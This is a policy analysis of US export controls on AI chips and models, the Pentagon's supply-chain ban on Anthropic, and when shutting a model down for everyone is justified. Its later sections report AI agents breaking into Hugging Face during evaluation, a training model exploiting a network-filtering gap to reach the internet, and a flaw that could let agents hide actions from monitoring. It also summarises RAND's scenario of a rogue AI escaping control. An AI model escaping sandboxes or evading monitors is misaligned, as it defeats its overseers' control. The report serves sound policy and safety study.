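| Nationality | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreigners doing harmless work, including the supplier's own staff | Citizens who misuse the item, and foreigners with false papers |
| Destination | Licenses for AI chips sent to Malaysia | Every hospital and university in the country | Buyers who ship through another country or rent abroad |
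| Named entity | The US Entity List | The company's harmless divisions and its partners | Companies not yet on the list, or trading under a new name |
| Ownership | Companies with an ultimate parent in China | Subsidiaries with no part in the parent's conduct | Independent firms working for the target |
| End use | Chips for training military models | Honest customers who can't prove what they do | Users who lie, or change their plans after the sale |
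| Quantity | A limit on rented computing power | Large harmless users | Users who stay under the limit or split their orders |

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai uses a subsidiary in Singapore to rent chips in Thailand, where it trains a military model. A ban on shipping chips to China doesn't stop the training. If officials blacklist the laboratory by name, the Thai data center may not know that the subsidiary belongs to it. A rule based on ownership covers the subsidiary, but it also covers a sister company that sells shoes online. A rule against training military models addresses the government's concern most directly, but the data center would have to find out what its customer is training.

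The United States combines several criteria to decide which AI chip sales to restrict. In October 2023, a year after its first broad controls on AI chips, it extended them to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was to stop such companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The government also began to consider a chip's performance relative to its size, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match the power of a restricted one.

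The same update expanded the license requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A university in Jordan or Armenia now needed a license too. But officials would normally approve applications for buyers outside the embargoed countries, unless the buyer had a parent company in one of them. Most buyers who weren't the target could therefore expect paperwork and delay but not a refusal.

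A limit on quantity can also apply to a whole country. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, set new conditions for selling some AI chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the quantity that US customers receive. The limit protects American buyers from shortages, but it doesn't determine which Chinese companies get the chips, so BIS also requires recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

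### What the June order rested on

Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Three days later, Rozenshtein wrote that the department was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which allow BIS to tell a company through an "is informed" letter that it needs a license for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

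An "is informed" letter can single out one supplier, and the June order bound only Anthropic. But the order described the users Anthropic had to cut off only as foreign nationals, probably because the deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

The rule may explain why the order distinguished foreigners from Americans, as Christakis argues, but it doesn't explain why the order treated Canadians the same as Russians. The rule assigns each foreigner to a country, so Commerce could apparently have required licenses only for nationals of U.S. adversaries. Anthropic still couldn't have checked nationality in time, so the models would probably have gone offline anyway, but allied governments would have had less reason to feel targeted.

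It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Export law most clearly covers model weights, since they are the technology itself, but API customers never receive the weights. A control on weights alone would have affected few people other than Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

A model's dangerous answers might also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of a model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify blocking harmless outputs, such as recipes and spreadsheets, for all foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't tell them apart from the dangerous ones. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

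Access to a running model is the hardest to treat as an export. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations. It had also long held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Someone who chats with Fable 5 uses software in much the same way.

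In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such use. The bill had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

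The order therefore had a plausible basis if it was meant to stop dangerous outputs that the safeguards had failed to block, but a much weaker one if it was meant as a general ban on foreigners using a hosted model.

### Why officials couldn't simply ban the models at home

Officials had apparently wanted the models offline for Americans too, but export law has long not restricted domestic use. In the 1990s, the government restricted exports of strong encryption, but Americans could still use it.

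Christakis also considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An American company offering a model to Americans doesn't obviously meet that test, though the government could have argued that foreign hackers would exploit the flaw. The act also exempts "informational materials", and Anthropic could have argued that this covers a service that produces text.

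The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its own orders first and direct the supply of materials and services. It is designed to make companies produce things, so it would be an awkward way to make one withdraw a product. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug, and testing models before release was voluntary under the administration's executive order.

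Christakis allows that American lawyers might find another theory, but a novel one would have invited a court challenge.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Five months later the government issued a rule on remote access, which had taken much longer to prepare. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had been barred from buying the most advanced American AI chips, even for use abroad, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Data centers in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve these companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

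The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments until January 19, 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

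A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About two dozen countries are under such embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip can calculate:

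$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

Here *R* is the chip's maximum rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it works with. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989.5 trillion of these per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

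| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The new limit is low for companies that build large models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. As chips improve, customers reach the new limit with fewer of them. A customer can exceed it with 223 B300s, which fit in four of Nvidia's largest standard racks.

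BIS applies an older test too. A 2023 rule requires a license for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now interprets this to include any data center where such a company uses more than half the computing power. The tests can give different results:

| Data center | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP | License needed for its chips? |
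|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes, because of the share |
| 100,000 H100s | 800 | 0.8% | 12.7 million | Yes, because of the amount |

BIS says the 2023 rule always meant this, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the 2009 advice that renting out computing power is not subject to export rules. A data center that relied on that advice could now learn that it had been part of a violation for three years.

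The new limit has its own legal weakness. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued the rule without the Act. BIS may answer that it is regulating chips, which it clearly has the authority to control, and that remote access only determines when a chip needs a license. WilmerHale doubts that this argument covers every part of the rule, particularly where the rule seems to require a license for the service itself.

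### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier usually has no contact with the people who rent the chips, so BIS expects it to get information from the data center:

1. The supplier asks for the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
2. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping.
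3. If the supplier ships without a license, it must tell the data center that serving the listed companies above the limit later would require one.
4. If the data center does so anyway, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. Whoever holds them needs a license, even if they had no part in importing them.

The checks also extend to indirect users. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies if a customer from an unlisted country trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies the company with one. A French software firm could therefore count toward the limit because of whom it sells to. This makes it harder for a target to evade the rule through an intermediary, but data centers must know much more about their honest customers.

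Data centers may respond by refusing more customers than the law requires. A small company with a Chinese shareholder might rent twenty chips, which would barely affect the total. But the operator would still have to investigate the company, and could decide the rent isn't worth the trouble. That refusal would be spillover, even though the rule allows the rental.

A determined company can still stay under both tests. It could rent 700 H100s from each of ten large, unconnected operators and have 7,000 in all. BIS counts data centers together only if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. BIS can send "is informed" letters about particular shipments, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

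The rule's text also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. If renting 800 H100s in Thailand would trigger the rule for a Chinese company, it could rent the same number in Texas unless another restriction applied.

### How much does the rule affect allies?

Data centers in most allied countries can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers. According to Katten, the main question for a European project is who its customers are. If a French data center has 100,000 H100s and rents 800 to a Chinese company, it can apply for a license or rent that company only 757. It doesn't have to disconnect anyone else. Anthropic had no such option in June, partly because the order set no threshold below which a foreigner could keep using the models.

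The treatment of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is much less selective. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to be used for smuggling, so advanced AI chips sent to any of them now need a license, whoever will use them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will decide license applications case by case, considering how well each country enforces export rules and how closely it works with the United States. A university in Singapore could face a delay because of smuggling by companies it has never dealt with. Smugglers may move to a country not yet on the list, though BIS can add more countries.

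Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can still receive chips in these five countries without a license if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor there. The exemption spares many users of American clouds, but it depends on who owns the company, not on the risk of smuggling. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for transactions in which every party has advance approval.

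Israeli chip designers may be the clearest case of spillover. To stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having foreign factories make them, BIS requires a license before a factory transfers certain advanced chips whose designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in particular groups of countries can become authorized, and Israel isn't in those groups. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that aren't already approved, many of which have nothing to do with China. The total effect will depend on how quickly BIS approves them.

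The rule loosens the control on closed model weights, meaning those that developers don't publish. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for these weights in January 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally removed the category in November 2026. This spares developers a license requirement for running their models in foreign data centers. The government now has detailed rules for renting 758 chips but no export category for the weights of the models trained on them. To restrict a model's weights again, BIS would probably have to send another "is informed" letter or write a new rule.

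### Carve-outs

Carve-outs exempt named parties or activities from a restriction. Officials use them to spare bystanders, but a target may be able to use them too.

General licenses, which are common, let anyone who meets their conditions go ahead without applying, while an ordinary license allows a particular transaction after an application. In 2023 BIS issued two temporary general licenses with its chip controls, partly to protect supply chains that served companies headquartered in less sensitive countries. Without them, an American company that had parts made in China for its own products might have needed a separate license for each shipment.

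A government can also approve a recipient in advance. In 2024 BIS created a program for foreign data centers that met its security requirements. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that suppliers could then ship to an approved data center under one general authorization. This works like an allowlist, and a data center in a country under suspicion could have qualified once instead of for every purchase. The November rule abolished the data center program, although a more general version remains.

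The main exception to the November limit is for "commercial recommender systems", tools that online shops and social media companies use only to rank or suggest products and content. A data center can provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for such a system if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so someone has to check what is running on them. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict its text. The text exempts recommender systems, while the introduction gives their operators only 90 days before they need a license.

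Wind-down periods give people time to stop or find a substitute. Data centers that were already serving listed companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive. These periods keep data centers from having to break contracts immediately, but they also help the target. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s could use them for another 4.3 million chip-hours in 90 days.

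A long wind-down makes the most sense when the danger builds up slowly. Three more months of training probably matter less than the years of training a rule is meant to prevent. In June, officials feared that anyone could immediately exploit a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, so they allowed no wind-down. If Anthropic was right that the flaw was minor, a few days' delay would have added little risk and given customers time to prepare.

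Humanitarian exceptions protect people's access to what they need, whatever their government or neighbors have done. US sanctions often allow food and medicine sales and relief work. The November rule has no comparable general exception, and BIS allows none of the standard license exceptions for its data center limit. This may do little harm now, because a hospital in Lebanon or Haiti is very unlikely to rent 758 H100s. A ban on using a hosted model could do more harm, because even a single nurse with a phone might depend on that model.

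An exception for hospitals would also have to be practical. In June, Anthropic might have found it as hard to verify that a user worked at a hospital as to verify the user's nationality. A list of named organizations, like the June 26 list, avoids this problem but leaves out any hospital that officials didn't think to include.

### How the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic reached other companies

The government can also act against an American supplier by refusing to buy its products and stopping contractors from using them on government work. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the export order.

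Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

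The ban covers only a contractor's work on federal contracts. It takes effect through a standard clause in those contracts, which prohibits using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". A company that makes parts for both fighter jets and airliners could still use Claude for the airliner parts, but not to design the fighter parts. It may also have to find out whether its subcontractors use Claude for that work.

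But the limits of the clause are unclear. The company may pay all its employees through one payroll system that contains Claude, and the same engineers may use the same software to work on both kinds of aircraft. Some contractors may therefore remove Claude completely, because that is safer than certifying that it is never used in government work. Anthropic would lose commercial business that the Pentagon had no power to ban, and the contractors would lose a tool they were allowed to keep using for other customers.

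Courts have reached different conclusions about the two laws. On August 27 a federal court in California struck down the designation made under one of them, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The court held that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith didn't create such a risk. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

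On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers a risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this wording covers training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the failed negotiations, not because of Anthropic's public statements. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling applies to Pentagon work and doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

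The appeals court accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" rather than use a narrower measure, because reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This is a reasonable argument in an emergency, but it would justify a broad ban in almost any large organization, since checking each use takes time.

National Law Review warns that the ruling could affect many other suppliers. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills can also deny the government a service, so officials might call that ability a supply-chain risk. If they did, a provider could be at a disadvantage for building selective access controls, which make a shutdown more precise. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She feared that the government could otherwise use the law against any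 contractor that enforced terms the government disliked.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work unless the court or the Pentagon changes the designation.

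## When is it right to shut a model down for everyone?

The Pentagon defended its broad ban on Anthropic partly by arguing that a narrower measure would take too long. Delay can be a good reason to give up on a selective measure. Selective measures can also fail when nobody knows who the target is, or when the target can act through accounts the provider has approved. A full shutdown avoids these problems, but it makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes to everyone who loses the model.

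### Why selective measures fail

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. A provider can act on less information than a government, because it can close an account without knowing who owns it. But it can't tell which account to close if the attacker's requests look like everyone else's.

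A company that doesn't know which target to cut off doesn't always need to shut the model down for everyone. In a 2023 scenario by O'Brien and colleagues about stolen chip secrets, the company instead limits how many prompts most customers can send per hour.

How long a provider can spend looking for the target depends on how quickly the harm can be done. The Chinese labs that distilled Claude needed millions of exchanges, so Anthropic had time to watch for patterns before banning accounts. But an attacker who wants help with a single exploit may finish in an afternoon.

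O'Brien and colleagues use another scenario to show how approved accounts can become a problem. Company C has offered its model through an API for six months, and its filters have prevented misuse. Then the weights of another company's model leak. People use the leaked model to write prompts that get past Company C's filters, and Company C can't fix the filters fast enough. Its model soon gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies.

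Company C automatically removes users whose attacks it detects, but it misses many others. It considers limiting access to its testers and customers on an allowlist, but decides against this because attackers might use the leaked model to hack into those accounts and continue from there. The company therefore withdraws the model from everyone, giving priority to moving safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defenses, tests them and restores service.

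The company rejects the allowlist because even trusted customers' accounts are insecure. If ten hospitals could sign in only with physical security keys and from their own networks, their accounts would be much harder to hijack, and the company might have kept them connected. The scenario is a good argument for full shutdown only if the provider hasn't secured its most important accounts in advance.

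Sometimes no user is at fault. O'Brien and colleagues mention a model that proves unreliable in critical infrastructure, or one that interacts dangerously with other autonomous agents. Blocking particular users would not help in these cases, but the developer may be able to withdraw the model from the affected use, such as running a power grid, and keep it available for other uses.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down an AI model could cost lives in some industries. They cite the emergency stops in nuclear plants, stock exchanges and elevators as precedents for a shutdown, but engineers generally design those systems to be safe when they stop. A hospital may not have designed its software to work without the model.

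### A worked example

Suppose a target is using a shared model to attack companies. All the numbers here are invented, and the costs are in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. The provider has three options:

- **Do nothing.** The attacks cost *H* a day.
- **Ban the target selectively.** This stops 80% of the harm and costs other users 1 a day, so the total is 0.2*H* + 1.
- **Shut the model down.** This stops all the harm and costs other users 20 a day.

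The shutdown leads to a smaller loss than the ban when 20 is less than 0.2*H* + 1, that is, when *H* exceeds 95. It leads to a smaller loss than doing nothing when *H* exceeds 20.

| Daily harm (*H*) | Do nothing | Selective ban | Full shutdown | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 20 | Ban |
| 50 | 50 | 11 | 20 | Ban |
| 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 | Ban or shutdown |
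| 200 | 200 | 41 | 20 | Shutdown |

Suppose the provider needs five days to build the ban. Until then, its only options are to do nothing or to shut the model down. If *H* is between 20 and 95, the best course is to shut the model down first and switch to the ban when it is ready.

At *H* = 50, for example, the total loss is 375 if the provider shuts the model down for five days and then uses the ban for 25. The loss is 525 if the provider leaves the model running until the ban is ready, and 600 if it keeps the model shut down for all 30 days. If *H* is 10, the provider should leave the model running while it builds the ban.

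The threshold of 95 depends heavily on how well the ban works. If *S* is the daily cost of a shutdown to other users, *s* is the daily cost of the ban to them, and ℓ is leakage under the ban, a shutdown costs less than the ban when

$$H > \frac{S - s}{\ell}$$

In the example, the threshold is (20 − 1) / 0.2 = 95. If the ban stopped 95% of the harm, the threshold would rise to 380. If it stopped only half, for instance because the target had hijacked approved accounts, the threshold would fall to 38.

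### What the example leaves out

Decision makers rarely know *H*. Suppose they see a 90% chance that it is 5 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The expected value is 104.5, so a full shutdown has the lowest expected cost even though the danger is probably small. If an investigation then shows that *H* is 5, the provider can switch to the ban, which costs 2 a day instead of 20. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason for a short shutdown and a quick investigation than for a long shutdown.

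The people estimating *H* may also have a stake in the result. A provider loses revenue when it shuts down a model, so it has a reason to understate the danger. Officials may be blamed for an attack but don't bear the losses from the interruption, which gives them a reason to overstate the danger. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how large the danger was.

A shutdown can keep doing damage after the model returns, because customers may lose trust in the provider and move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues worry that safety-conscious companies will fall behind careless ones as a result. They suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset this. Suppose the loss of trust does damage of 300, however short the shutdown. At *H* = 50, shutting down for the first five days saves only 150, so it is no longer worthwhile.

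Substitute models reduce the loss to honest users, but they also help the target. If the target could do half as much damage with another company's model, the total loss would be 20 + 0.5*H* under a full shutdown. Under the ban, it would be 1 + 0.6*H*, because half of the harm the ban stopped would resume elsewhere. The shutdown would then be better than the ban only if *H* exceeded 190. If the other model were just as useful to the target, neither measure would prevent any harm. Anthropic's June test suggested that this was the case for the flaws in Amazon's report.

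### How OpenAI stopped first and narrowed later

OpenAI followed this approach twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then assessed the workloads one by one. In mid-August, many workloads were still waiting for secure environments, and safety research had priority.

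OpenAI also adopted a rule for individual alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity that triggered a warning of a serious security violation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false. Like the shutdown in the example, this can cause some unnecessary interruptions, but it reduces harm while people investigate.

On September 20, a model in training exploited a gap in network filtering to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not occur.

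OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, after 11 days, but didn't announce this until October 23.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These results support the decision to stop more than the one faulty run, because fixing only the original gap would have left other routes open.

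The evidence that restarting was safe comes mainly from OpenAI. After the July incident, the company said it would slow or stop work that poses an "unacceptable safety risk", but it decides for itself when a risk becomes acceptable again. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

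The September changes affected research environments, which are separate from the ones customers use, so the disruption seems to have mostly delayed OpenAI's own research. OpenAI would probably have found an 11-day stop much harder to accept if hospitals and banks had lost their models too.

### Who can order a shutdown, and on what grounds?

Laws and proposals differ in who makes the decision and whether that person has to consider other users.

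| Law or proposal | Who decides | Test | Duty to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Conditions in its own safety plan | Consider disruption to critical infrastructure, "as appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General duty of proportionality |
| UK amendment, proposed in 2026 | The Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe there is an AI emergency posing a catastrophic risk | None stated |

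SB 1047 would have applied to the most expensive models. Before training one, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down promptly, according to Inside Global Tech. They would also have had to describe in advance when they would use that ability. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

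The final bill required developers to take into account, "as appropriate," the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was an unusually direct reference to bystanders, but it was weak because it left much to the developer's judgment and did not mention ordinary customers. The shutdown requirement also covered only models under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to copies of open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the law California passed a year later did not include a shutdown requirement.

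The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the concern is a systemic risk, the Commission can instead accept a binding promise of better safeguards, which would let customers keep using the model.

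A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency. The Act does not specifically require the Commission to consult the model's users. EU law generally requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that would work, which should favor restricting a model over recalling it.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and medicine. Authorities can sometimes order their withdrawal, but according to Mondaq, it is unclear how this would work if a system is hosted outside the EU and causes harm inside it. The same problem could arise with a general-purpose model on American servers, though a company with many European customers would still have a strong reason to comply.

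Britain has no equivalent power designed for an AI emergency. Its export controls, like those of the United States, would not directly stop a domestic company from using domestic technology. The Labour MP Sobel therefore proposed that regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of an AI system or an entire data center (*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). He told Parliament on June 2 that the power would be a last resort (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

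The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to essential services would count as such a risk, but the amendment does not require the minister to consider whether the shutdown would itself cause it. Nor does it require the minister to try stopping one AI system before closing a data center, which might also hold hospital records and bank software.

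The amendment includes some checks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate. Data centers would have to hold regular emergency exercises. If officials took direct action because they suspected a data center of breaking the rules, its operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel the measure or order compensation. The amendment gives the data center's customers no similar right.

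Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists Sobel's proposal among those for debate in the House of Commons on June 16. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. This suggests that the Commons had not added Sobel's version to the bill. Even if Parliament adopted Sobel's text, ministers would have to make regulations before anyone could use the power.

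### When the AI itself is the target

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) imagines a much more extreme emergency, in which an AI system has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens large numbers of people. Closing accounts would not help, because the system no longer depends on its developer's servers. Vermeer considers only measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that would have global effects.

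One option is to shut down the internet, which could make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- **Stop routing.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone would stop telling other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
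- **Shut down the domain name system's root servers.** Nine of the twelve organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses, which don't require a lookup.
- **Disconnect cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some of it.

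Shutting down the internet to contain an AI could do enormous damage to everyone else, because industrial control systems, banks, emergency services and armed forces all depend on it. The shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to coordinate the removal without the internet.

Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. He estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. A windowless metal building could weaken a pulse tenfold, so some data centers might survive while the surrounding power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

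Vermeer argues that attacking power and communications, even to stop an AI that threatened humanity, would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had access to protected machines and backups, the attack could leave people worse off. A broader measure can therefore cause much more spillover and still leave substantial leakage, unlike the full shutdown in the worked example, which always stops all the harm.

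Specialized AI tools might be more selective. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete its copies. Both would have to break into other people's computers and spread, so they could also escape control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. The study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, so it doesn't show that every response would fail. He suggests that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut power to a group of data centers with much less damage. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, so that governments can act quickly at local and national levels without relying on a worldwide shutdown.

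## How can those who depend on a shared system be protected?

People who depend on a shared model rarely have a say in whether it is withdrawn. They can still limit the damage, but nearly everything that helps has to be ready beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues divide their 2023 plan for withdrawing dangerous models into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and much of what protects users belongs to preparation.

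### Preparing for a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. Their contract would require the customer to have a fallback and would protect the developer if it restricts the model in an emergency. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

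The consultancy Forrester gave similar advice to customers after the June 2026 suspension. Its *Total Recall* tells companies to list every process that depends on a particular model, build software that can send requests to another provider, and test the substitute before they need it. Testing matters because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. Companies should also ask suppliers which models their products contain, since a hospital that has never bought access to a model may still depend on one through its appointment software.

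The provider has to know which customers to call first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting them into individual subscribers, commercial users and safety-critical users. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individuals, but a company whose software supports patients in a mental health crisis needs a phone call and help finding a replacement.

Contracts can also pressure a provider to restore a dangerous model too early, for example by guaranteeing a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend emergency exceptions, and clear refund terms before the model is released. An exception makes it easier for the provider to act safely but may leave customers without compensation.

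| Protection | What it takes beforehand | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback model | Adapted instructions and a trial on real work | The same order or fault affects both models |
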